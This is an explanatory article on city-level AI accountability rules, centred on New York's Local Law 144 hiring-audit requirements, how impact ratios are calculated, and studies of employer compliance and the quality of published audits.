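# City rules for AI accountability: hiring audits, algorithm registers, purchasing and surveillance ordinances

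## What cities can require of AI, and how to judge the results

City rules for AI accountability are local laws, contract terms and internal policies that make an organization answer for how its AI systems treat people. Cities began to adopt them in the late 2010s, while larger governments were still debating whether to act. New York City's rule on hiring software is among the best known. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain software to score or rank job candidates must publish a yearly audit showing how the results differ by sex and by race or ethnicity. Later that year, 155 student investigators for the study *Null Compliance* (2024) searched for these audits at 391 employers and found 18.

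The other 373 employers may or may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such software, and the law leaves each employer to judge whether its own use counts. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), a report by the New York City Public Advocate, the city's elected watchdog, describes the law as the first of its kind in the country and as typical of a period in which states and municipalities have had to devise their own approaches without broad national legislation. How much a city can achieve on its own depends a good deal on the position it acts from.

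### Regulator, buyer and operator

Most AI systems in a city involve two parties. The vendor sells or licenses the system, and often built it. The deployer is the employer, agency or police force that uses the system on people. A city can regulate businesses in its territory, buy technology, and run its own systems.

A city regulates by passing ordinances and penalizing those who break them. American cities get this power from their states, and its extent varies. Under a doctrine called Dillon's Rule, a city may do only what the state has authorized, and courts resolve any reasonable doubt about a power against the city, according to *Resources on Local Government Authority* (2024) from MARC, the regional council for greater Kansas City. Under home rule, a city may do anything that the state has not expressly prohibited and that does not conflict with state statute. Even a home rule city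 is subject to preemption, the power of a higher level of government to displace a lower one's rules. In a review of state laws for the National League of Cities, Bauer, Funk and colleagues (2024) found that 51 percent of states limited local authority over at least one of AI, delivery robots and facial recognition.

A city's power to regulate by ordinance is also weaker outside its limits. According to *Null Compliance*, New York can regulate employers in its jurisdiction but not developers and platforms domiciled elsewhere, and most employers who use hiring software lease it from such companies. Employment discrimination law also focuses on the employer's decision about a worker, for which a software platform is typically not directly responsible. So New York put the duty to audit on the employer that deploys the software, which the city can at least find because it has an office and staff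 there. But the employer and the auditor it hires usually lack direct access to the vendor's training data and the system's inner workings, where they would look for the cause of a disparity.

A vendor outside a city's jurisdiction, in another state or country, can agree by contract to conditions that the city council could not impose by ordinance. If the vendor breaks them, the city can withhold payment or end the contract. An article in Tech Policy Press describes the usual process, in which the city publishes a request for proposals, staff score the bids, and the city negotiates a contract with the winner that lists each side's obligations. The city can ask for evidence about the system at each step.

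Vendors can refuse a city's demands. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that was comparing bids for translation software when one company declared its accuracy figure proprietary and would not share it. Polsky and Doty are still optimistic that agencies could change the market by settling on common terms, because state and local agencies make up a significant part of AI companies' business and the companies do not want to build one product for California and another for Texas. (Doty works on AI for San José, which leads a coalition that promotes such terms.) A single city has much less bargaining power. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) reports that a team in San Antonio wrote responsible-AI requirements into its large purchases and quickly realized that it lacked the market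 leverage to succeed. San Antonio is the seventh-largest city in the United States, so most other cities presumably have even less leverage.

A city has the most authority over its own departments. A mayor or council can order an agency to test a system, disclose it or switch it off without any private company's consent. But cities often don't know which AI systems their departments use. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), an interview study of city employees, covers uses as varied as license plate readers, public meeting summaries and snow plow routing. One employee said the city had never bought anything related to AI, but colleagues in the same city said it had.

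Cities also usually run AI systems that they did not build. No city in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) developed complex AI systems entirely in-house, and the study concludes that vendors' product logic partly shapes how city services evolve. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis on AI and public space, proposes that cities handle AI systems as they should handle streets, by commissioning them, evaluating them, and after a time commissioning them again. Cities would then have to decide again whether to keep using a system, which often doesn't happen today.

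### Five mechanisms

City rules on AI mostly combine five mechanisms: the audit, the public register, the contract term, prior approval by elected officials, and the ban.

An audit is a systematic evaluation of a system, usually against criteria set in advance. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by their tie to the organization they audit. An internal auditor belongs to the organization, an external auditor works for it under contract, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, has no such tie. New York's law requires an independent auditor, but Cen and Alur class that auditor as external because the employer hires it. An audit can examine results that a system has already produced, or it can test the system before anyone uses it on the public, which is called a pre-deployment assessment. Cen and Alur argue that an auditor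 should at least be able to submit queries of its own choosing to the system and observe the answers, because that evidence clearly comes from the system itself. A city whose rules bind only deployers may struggle to guarantee even this access, because the vendor controls the system.

A public register is a list, normally a website, of the algorithms a government uses, with a short description of each. Amsterdam and Helsinki both set one up. By itself, a register only informs people, since a system does not have to pass any test to be listed. It also depends on what officials choose to enter. The commentary *Dutch Comfort* (2021) describes the entries in these two cities as largely uncontentious bureaucratic uses.

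A contract term is a condition that a vendor accepts in return for the city's business. It might require the vendor to disclose how it tested the product or to explain how the system generates its outputs. The term binds only companies that want the sale, and it has little effect unless the city later checks that the vendor complied.

Prior approval means an agency must win a vote of elected officials before it acquires or uses a technology. US cities apply it mainly to surveillance equipment, through surveillance ordinances. Ordinary purchasing rules don't guarantee such a vote, because only some cities put every contract before a public council meeting.

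A ban forbids a use outright, either for a fixed period or permanently. The city doesn't have to make technical judgments about particular products, but it gives up any benefit they might have brought. It still has to define what is banned, and it needs someone to notice when an agency uses it anyway.

A city can impose audits or bans on private businesses as well as its own departments, if state law allows. Registers, contract terms and prior approval mostly govern what the city itself buys and runs.

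### Cities as laboratories

The usual argument for letting smaller governments go first comes from a 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case about ice. In 1925 Oklahoma had made it a misdemeanor to manufacture ice for sale without a license, and let officials refuse a license where existing plants already met local demand. The Court struck the law down, but Justice Louis Brandeis thought the state should have been free to try it. He wrote in dissent that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory", the line that gave the argument its name. On this view, the rest of the country can watch without risk. The majority replied that calling a law an experiment does not free it from constitutional limits, and that applies to cities too.

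Others have since applied the idea to cities. Bauer and colleagues quote the League's president, who calls municipalities "laboratories of democracy". Verhulst, Young and Sloane (2021), in *The AI Localism Canvas*, call the governance of AI below the national level "AI localism", and Marcucci, González Alarcón and Verhulst (2025), in *AI Localism*, describe cities as first-mover regulators of AI. The idea makes sense because local officials see what a system does to residents sooner than a national ministry does, a bad ordinance harms only one city, and many cities can try different things at once.

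Trying a policy is easier than learning from it. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) lists what a policy experiment needs: a hypothesis, policies that differ in a way that tests it, controls for other possible explanations, data collection and analysis, a written account of the findings, and repetition with adjustments. Wiseman and Owen accept rough versions of all these, since governments seldom achieve laboratory rigor. For a city AI rule, the minimum would be some variation between places or periods, a measured outcome, and a government that changes its policy because of what it learned.

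*Null Compliance* reconstructs the reasoning behind New York's hiring law as the expectation that applicants who can read the audits will make better-informed choices about where to apply, and that employers and vendors will respond by using fairer tools. The law should therefore be judged by its effect on discrimination in hiring, and posting audits online is at best a step toward reducing it. But the city keeps no central collection of the audits, and the study concludes that researchers cannot know whether the law has made discrimination better or worse.

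San Antonio came closer to the model. Royall's team ran nearly 30 pilots with fixed end dates, tested the outcomes, and reported to the city's leaders before those leaders committed to a product. The pilots tested AI products, though. A comparable trial of an accountability rule, applying it to some agencies or employers but not others, would be harder to arrange, and such trials are much rarer.

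One objection to city oversight of AI is that cities may lack the capacity for it. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* calls it a paradox that local government, the level with the fewest resources, has become a central testing ground for AI. An office that can barely run a program has few resources left to evaluate it. Wiseman and Owen point out that managers who believe in a program would rather spend an extra dollar running it than collecting data about it, and that its sponsors may not want figures that could undercut their earlier claims.

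A second problem is that cities differ. Cheng and Li (2019), in *Laboratories of Democracy*, show in a formal model that decentralized government produces more learning about policies if, and only if, the districts are sufficiently alike. Wiseman and Owen compare the American states to a laboratory with fifty animals, all different. New York has more than eight million residents and a large technology industry, and a city of 80,000 may be unable to administer a rule that New York's agencies can. AI systems also tend to work less well in new places, for much the same reason. Royall reports that classification algorithms trained on closed campuses in midwestern cities often failed on the streets of San Antonio.

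A city bears the full cost of an experiment while its neighbors can copy the result for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first. In *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, Dorf and Sabel (1998) proposed that regional and national bodies require local governments to share what they find. The nearest equivalent for AI is voluntary. In a 2020 op-ed, Verhulst and Sloane announced a plan for a database of every instance of AI localism, to be run from The GovLab, a research center at New York University. The resulting repository holds over 100 case studies, according to The GovLab's *What does AI Localism look like in action*. Yet The GovLab's *AI Localism in Action* (August 2025) still described local initiatives as rarely monitored or shared across jurisdictions.

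The policies that spread may not be the ones that work, either. Tyler and Gerken (2021), in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy*, argue that political networks drive much of the experimentation that people credit to state governments. Interest groups draft a bill and take it wherever they have influence, whether or not the last version succeeded. Livermore (2017), in *The Perils of Experimentation*, adds that decentralization can generate too much socially harmful information. With AI rules, for example, a company could find a way around one city's definition and reuse that workaround in the next.

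Good evidence can also arrive too late to matter. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, Scott Wallsten observes that a new program creates groups with a stake in it long before it yields usable data, and that by then people are arguing about who would lose if it ended rather than whether it worked. New York's law, for example, created a market for bias auditors within months. Wallsten advises deciding beforehand what would count as success or failure, though he doubts that politicians can often agree on it.

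These objections leave little support so far for the claim that cities show which AI rules reduce harm. But employers, vendors and agencies have to respond to a rule once it is in force. A larger government can learn from their responses before it copies the rule's text, even where nobody measured the final outcome.

### Five questions for each case

City rules differ so much in form that comparing their compliance rates is of little use. The following questions apply to all of the rules.

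1. Who decides whether the rule applies? If the deployer decides, as in New York, a missing audit proves nothing. A rule that names the technologies it covers, or makes a public body rule on doubtful cases, leaves less room for this.

2. What must the deployer or vendor show? The answer ranges from a paragraph of description to a statistic, a test result or a score above a set threshold. A demand for disclosure alone can leave a harmful system fully compliant.

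3. Who checks it? The checker may work for the organization, work under contract to it, or stand outside it altogether. It also matters whether officials go looking for violations or wait for complaints, because people rarely complain about software they do not know a deployer has used on them.

4. What follows from a bad result? New York's law penalizes an employer for failing to publish an audit and attaches no penalty to what the audit reveals, although other discrimination law still applies. In a purchase, a bad result can cost the vendor the contract.

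5. Who can stop use? It may be a council, a department head, a court, or only the deployer itself. Formal power also has to survive practical dependence: a city that has built a service around one vendor's product may hold the right to end the contract and have nothing to put in its place.

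## New York's hiring audit law: what it requires and how the audit is calculated

The New York City Council passed the hiring audit law, Local Law 144, on November 10, 2021. The mayor neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became law that December with a start date of January 1, 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, had to turn its few short definitions into working rules. DCWP published one draft in September 2022 and another in December, and held a hearing on each. Employers, vendors, law firms and advocacy groups sent so many comments that DCWP postponed enforcement to April 15, 2023, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. When DCWP issued the final rule, it postponed enforcement again, to July 5, 2023, CIO Dive reported.

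### Duties and penalties

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. An AEDT is, roughly, software whose score, ranking or recommendation substantially assists or replaces a human decision. A job counts as in the city if the employee works at least part time in an office there, or works remotely but is assigned to one.

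An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it within the past year. The employer must also post on its website a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

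The law requires the notice to let candidates request an alternative selection process, but under DCWP's rules employers don't have to provide one. An employer can also give notice once, on its careers page, without naming a position. Ten business days later, it can use the tool for any job it posts.

The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or hold a financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. A vendor can commission an audit and share it with its customers, but only the employer is liable if no valid audit exists.

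The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is each failure to give notice. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe $44,000 if the city charged every day at the maximum. Any fine depends on the city finding violations, and a State Comptroller's audit in December 2025 called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

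### Which software counts

The law's definition of an AEDT begins with any software based on AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. It excludes spreadsheets, junk email filters and similar tools. DCWP also excludes software that only transcribes an interview, and software that searches a resume bank for people to invite, because those people have not yet applied.

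The employer must also use the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under DCWP's rules, an employer does this if it

1. relies solely on the output, with no other factors considered;
2. uses the output as one of several criteria and gives it more weight than any other; or
3. uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

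All three tests concern how the employer uses the software, so the same product can be an AEDT at one company and not at another. Suppose two employers license the same scoring tool. The first gives the score 40 percent of the weight in its decision, the interview 35 percent and work history 25 percent. The second gives the score 40 percent, the interview 40 percent and work history 20 percent. Only the first employer needs an audit, because it gives the score more weight than any other factor. The second gives the interview just as much weight as the score, so it doesn't need one, even though the score has the same influence on both decisions.

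The second employer would probably need an audit if it also rejected everyone below a certain score before the interviews. It would then be relying on the score alone at that stage, and the law covers screening at any point in the process. An employer that has never written down how much weight it gives each criterion has to estimate the weights, and outsiders cannot check the estimate.

The research institute Data & Society argued in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that DCWP's draft rules defined the tools too narrowly, since the Council meant to cover all those that substantially assist or replace human judgment. DCWP later narrowed the third test further. The September draft covered employers that used a score to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final rule covers only those that use it to overrule them. A recruiter who moves a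 few candidates up the list because of their scores may therefore fall outside the law.

Data & Society's objection seems right, because most people would say that a score worth 40 percent of a decision substantially assists it. However, DCWP said it changed the definition "to ensure greater focus", and a looser test might have required audits for quite minor software features. DCWP also widened the definition in one respect, by dropping a condition about how the developer had refined the model.

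### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 120 of the men and 72 of the women. The men's selection rate is 30 percent and the women's is 24 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 24 divided by 30, or 0.80.

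The usual test is the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines, under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio for women in this example is exactly 0.8. If the tool had selected 71 of them, the ratio would have been 0.79.

A single candidate should not matter that much, so the federal standard also includes a test of whether the gap is statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies both parts of the standard. For significance, the paper divides the gap between the two selection rates by its standard error and requires a result of at least 1.96. With 71 women selected, the ratio would be below 0.8, but the significance result would be about 1.86, so the gap would not meet the federal standard for adverse impact. New York requires auditors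 to calculate the ratio and employers to publish it, but does not require the significance test.

Auditors must calculate the ratios separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, called intersectional categories in the rules. The table shows two such combinations from the same 700 applicants, on the assumption that white men have the highest selection rate of any combination.

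| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 72 | 24% | 0.80 |
| White men | 180 | 63 | 35% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 60 | 12 | 20% | 0.57 |

Women's overall selection rate is at least four-fifths of men's, but the rate for Black women is far below four-fifths of the rate for white men. This ratio is lower because Black women are selected at a lower rate than women overall and are compared with white men, who are selected at a higher rate than men overall.

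These figures depend on how a company defines selection and on which applicants state their race and sex. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who have carried out audits under the law, ask a company to justify what it counts as being selected, because a ratio based on interviews can differ from one based on hires. Many applicants never state their race or sex. DCWP forbids auditors to infer it, so the calculation leaves these people out and the audit reports only how many there were. Such gaps can affect most of the data, as in the records that Bommasani and colleagues studied, where race was missing from about 60 percent.

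### When the tool gives a score

Many tools score candidates and let the employer decide what score is high enough. The September draft required auditors to compare each group's average score. Averages can hide large differences in how a tool treats groups when scores fall in a narrow range. If every candidate scores between 80 and 100, the ratio of one group's average to another's cannot fall below 0.8, however differently the tool treats them.

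The final rule instead uses a "scoring rate", which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is one group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's. This avoids the bunching problem but measures only one point in the distribution. If two groups of 100 people each have 50 people above the joint median, both scoring rates are 50 percent and the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the top ten scorers all came from one group and an employer interviewed only them, it would interview 10 percent of that group and nobody from the other, so the impact ratio for interviews would be zero.

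Filippi, Zannone and colleagues made this criticism in *Local Law 144* (2023), before DCWP had finished the rule. In one of their examples, two groups' scores follow bell curves with the same average but different spreads. The median-based ratio stays at 1.0 however much the spreads differ, but a high cutoff favors the group with the wider spread, and a low cutoff favors the other group.

Filippi and colleagues also tested the metric on 77,460 real candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models that scored people from 0 to 100, and it used 50 as its cutoff. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, which made 20 comparisons. In four of them, the ratios based on the median and on the company's cutoff fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for at least one group. In three of those four, the median-based ratio missed a disparity that appeared at the company's cutoff. For one model,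 the ratio for people of two or more races was 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cutoff.

The two methods agreed in 16 of 20 comparisons, which is not terrible. But this company's cutoff was in the middle of the scale, where the median should be a good guide. A company that interviews only the top 5 percent would be a harder test.

Filippi and colleagues propose averaging the ratio over every possible cutoff, or reporting the share of cutoffs at which it is at least 0.8. They accept that using the real cutoff is better when the auditor knows it. DCWP could have required every employer with a fixed cutoff to use that cutoff in its audit, which would have been easier to explain than either the median or an average over all cutoffs.

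### Small groups and pooled data

An auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The City of New York's sample audit shows why DCWP allowed this. One selection can change a small group's ratio so much that the ratio is weak evidence about the tool. Of the sample's 2,571 applicants, 17 are Native American or Alaska Native women. The tool selected seven of them, which gives a ratio of 0.789, the only one in the sample below 0.8. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90.

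Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who run an auditing company, want the city to drop the exclusion. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, they point out that some groups make up less than 2 percent of New York's population. Native American and Alaska Native women are 0.11 percent, and women of two or more races are 1.83 percent. An auditor whose data resembled the city's population could leave these groups out every year, although the law exists partly to protect them.

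When an auditor excludes a small group from the ratio calculations, the summary that the employer publishes must still give the auditor's reason, the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. The bigger flaw is the threshold for exclusion, which is 2 percent of the data. A minimum headcount would have made more sense, because the reliability of a ratio depends mostly on the number of people. In another of the city's samples, with 168 applicants, the auditor has to include a group of four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men because they are 2.4 percent of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 people, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is enough for a reliable ratio.

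DCWP also lets employers share an audit. An employer may rely on data from other companies that use the same tool, but only if the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before. The other companies may have hired for different kinds of jobs. Sharing an audit saves money and helps employers that have too few applicants for their own audit.

Pooling can also make disparities cancel out. Suppose one employer's version of a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and another's selects 20 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Each employer has an impact ratio of 0.5, but together they select 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.0.

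Combined results hid adverse impact at individual positions in data that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics, a vendor that screens applicants with online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Across all positions together, the tool recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and every racial group's ratio was above 0.8. When they examined each position separately, 10.6 percent of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. The applicants came from many countries, so these are not figures for New York. But the city's sample audit appears to merge data across positions and employers in the same way, so an audit that followed it could have missed the adverse impact at these positions.

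An employer with too little real data may use test data instead. DCWP sets no standard for test data and lets the auditor decide how much real data is enough. It does not limit where real data comes from or how old it may be, although the audit has to explain the data's source. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino saw published audits whose population breakdowns suggested the data came from outside New York. They recommend that audits use only the past 12 months of data, from hiring relevant to the city.

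### What the audit does not test

The law takes its categories from a form that employers file with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The form covers sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit does not have to examine age or disability, even when either might affect how a tool scores a recorded interview or timed game. An auditor may add other categories.

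The audit also does not have to show that the tool can identify good employees. A tool that picked candidates at random would be useless, but its impact ratios would be close to 1.0 in any large sample. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino make the general point that equal ratios do not confirm that a model evaluates qualifications accurately. They add that a model's figures leave out the human decisions that follow, such as who gets an offer.

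Lam and colleagues note that the disparate impact calculation is the only analysis the law explicitly requires. They consider that insufficient, and their own audits also check whether someone at the company is accountable for bias and whether the company has assessed the tool's risks.

### No passing score

The law does not define an acceptable impact ratio. In guidance from June 2023, DCWP told employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". In the city's sample audit of a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking the audit law.

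There are decent reasons for not setting a pass mark. The four-fifths rule is crude, and ratios from small samples can fall below 0.8 by chance. Bommasani and colleagues explain that adverse impact can justify an investigation and serve as evidence in a lawsuit, but does not necessarily mean that the employer broke the law. A fixed pass mark would have gone further than federal law, and it might have led employers to adjust results by race or sex until they passed, which carries legal risks. Publishing the results can still have consequences, since applicants can sue and DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

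Federal support for the ratio has also weakened since the city borrowed it, so a New York pass mark of 0.8 would be harder to defend today than in 2021. A 2025 executive order put disparate-impact theory under scrutiny. According to HRCI's *Regulatory Agendas Released* (2026), the EEOC now sees tension between its own collection of race and sex data and federal discrimination law, and it plans to propose rescinding recordkeeping rules in the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

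But an audit without a standard gives its readers little to act on. Lam and colleagues argue that an effective external audit must end in a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that regulators and the public can respond. Their own audits end in such an outcome, but none of their main criteria sets a minimum ratio, so a company passes by doing the analysis properly. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object more directly that an audit can find a model outside the four-fifths range "and no action would be taken".

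Under federal practice, a low ratio can prompt an investigation without settling whether the employer broke the law. New York could have copied that part too, without setting a pass mark. For example, the city could have required an employer with a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 to explain the disparity publicly, show that the tool predicts job performance, or look for a less discriminatory alternative. Any of these requirements would have made a result of 0.33 harder to ignore while leaving room for a legitimate defense.

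## How employers and auditors responded to New York's hiring law

Few employers published audits when the law took effect in July 2023. By early August, a pilot search for the paper *Null Compliance* had found 19 reports, 14 from employers and five from vendors, which are not required to publish. In September, Fleischer-Black followed tips from lawyers and auditors and found results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*).

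The main search ran from October 24 to November 9, 2023. The investigators were 155 Cornell University students who had an hour of training and earned extra credit. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages as a determined job seeker might.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
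| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. Some of the others may have sent the notice directly to applicants, which the law allows. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see such notices.

Of the 391 employers in the sample, 18 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit, and that share probably overstates how common posting was. The researchers drew the sample at random from a pool of 511 employers. Most of the pool came from a list of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates, mainly for professional jobs, to which the researchers added the top 100 internship providers and the employers from their pilot search. The pilot had found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 were in the pool, about 11 would be expected in the sample, which is more than half of the 18 that had posted audits.

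The students also had trouble identifying what they found. Employers put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs and downloadable files, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31 percent of the records that students thought might be audit reports actually were, and applicants without training would presumably do worse.

The researchers then emailed the employers to check for documents the students had missed. Of 387 employers contacted, 26 completed the survey, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. Two of the other three supplied an audit. The third said it used AEDTs elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs to comply with the law.

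That employer changed its hiring because of the law, but in the students' count it looks the same as a company that ignored it. It is unclear whether its New York applicants were better off, because no law makes employers measure the bias of human reviewers.

### What a missing audit means

*Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem. Null compliance means that the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation, because outsiders do not know whether the rule applied. The study gives seven reasons why a search might find nothing. Their legal consequences differ, as the right-hand column shows.

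| Possible reason | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use an AEDT | No |
| It uses one but does not know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its software falls outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk | Yes, if it is using the tool |
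| It sends its notice by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the city requires "clear and conspicuous" posting |

Researchers therefore don't know how many of the 391 employers the law covered, so they can count the employers that published audits but cannot calculate a compliance rate. The 18 audits would mean 90 percent compliance if the law covered 20 of the employers, but 9 percent if it covered 200. Later writers have often missed this. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a paper about a public employment agency in Barcelona, describes the sample as 391 "covered employers".

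Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who wrote a book about hiring algorithms, told the human resources association SHRM that the law was "absolutely toothless" and that employers' wide discretion made the low numbers unsurprising. She is right about the discretion, because the law's definition of a covered tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its score. Some employers seemed unsure whether the law applied to them. One posted an audit under a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not an AEDT. Others posted statements that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt them.

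*Null Compliance* recommends that the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. Employers would then have much less room to decide that their software falls outside the law, but outsiders still wouldn't know which employers use such software. A short public statement from each large employer on whether it uses any would provide most of that information with little effort.

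### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on it and found 116 audits in 44 reports. They counted each combination of tool and job position as a separate audit, so one report could contain several. The reports came from 31 organizations, some of them vendors, and covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

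Employers do not seem to have published more reports over that period. The collection included 25 reports from 2023 and 19 from 2024, 13 of which updated a 2023 report. The researchers could find no update to the other 12 reports from 2023, despite the yearly audit requirement. Some of those employers may have stopped using the tool, and some may not have been due for a new audit by November. This appears to be the latest full count, and *Applied and Filtered*, published in August 2026, still relies on it and on the Cornell search.

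About 75 percent of the reports used historical data, meaning records of real candidates, and 16 percent used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the remaining 9 percent used. Some of the test data was close to meaningless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, and since random scores do not depend on an applicant's group, the audit revealed nothing about the tool. Another audit's test data produced the same selection rate for every group.

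Because employers can pool their historical data, readers often could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all on tools from the vendor HireVue, seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling could make this legal, but an applicant who reads JetBlue's report may be learning about another company's candidates.

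Many reports also left out basic facts. The law requires employers to disclose when they began using the tool, but the researchers could not find that date for 86 percent of audits. They could not identify the job for 62 percent, though the law does not require employers to disclose it. Few reports gave the tool's version number, so a change in the ratios from 2023 to 2024 might reflect a fairer tool, a different product or different applicants.

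Readers also may not know how much of the hiring process an audit covers. Cen and Alur point out that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. This choice can affect whether an audit finds a disparity. At the Barcelona agency, women were 51.5 percent of registered job seekers and 49.8 percent of those hired. *Applied and Filtered* does not treat this difference as a sign of discrimination. At earlier stages, however, the ratio between the sexes was 0.79 for shortlisting to mid-salary jobs and 0.76 for full-time jobs.

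### Did the tools pass the four-fifths rule?

The two collections seem to disagree about the results. Of the 18 employer reports in *Null Compliance*, 13 were unique, and these contained 386 impact ratios. Nine of those ratios, or about 2 percent, were below 0.8. The paper's figure of 96 percent above the threshold, which others have repeated, does not match these counts. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits.

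Most of this difference comes from counting ratios in one case and reports in the other. The 13 reports had about 30 ratios each. If every ratio had an independent 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.8, a report with 30 ratios would have about a 50 percent chance of containing at least one below 0.8. This is a rough check, because the ratios in a report are not really independent, but it shows that most published ratios can be 0.8 or higher even though about half of published audits contain at least one that is lower.

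The low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from the breakdowns by race and by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women overall. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of nonwhite applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Auditors calculated the ratio in different ways. Under the rules, each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1.0, yet 54 percent of audits had at least one that did. In one of these audits, the auditor appeared to have chosen the comparison group only from groups that made up more than 2 percent of the data, and then reported a ratio for a smaller group with a higher rate. Most of the other audits with ratios above 1.0 came from a single auditor, whose method of combining data sometimes used a comparison group that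 did not have the highest rate.

*Null Compliance* found that employers had omitted 20 percent of ratios under the rule that allows groups making up less than 2 percent of the data to be left out. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

Missing demographic data is a bigger problem because it affects nearly everyone's ratios. In 83 percent of audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those who had. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing data could move each ratio. If the tool selected *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* applicants are missing data, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

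Suppose 200 applicants say they are Black and the tool selects 110, or 55 percent. The highest group's rate is 60 percent, so the impact ratio is 0.92. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all 100 were Black, the ratio would be 0.61 if the tool rejected all of them (110 of 300 selected) and 1.17 if it selected all of them (210 of 300).

On this method, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. But the method assumes that all the missing applicants belong to one group, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent. This figure is more useful, but it is still the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8, not an estimate of how many tools failed.

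Auditors could easily narrow the range, because they normally know how many of the missing applicants the tool selected, even without knowing their race. If it selected 55 of the 100 in the example, the worst case is that the 45 it rejected were all Black and the 55 it selected were not. Black applicants' selection rate would then be 110 out of 245 and the ratio 0.75, with the highest group's rate unchanged. The law requires auditors to report only the number of missing applicants, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that they also publish selection rates for those applicants.

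Some companies still drew confident conclusions from their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

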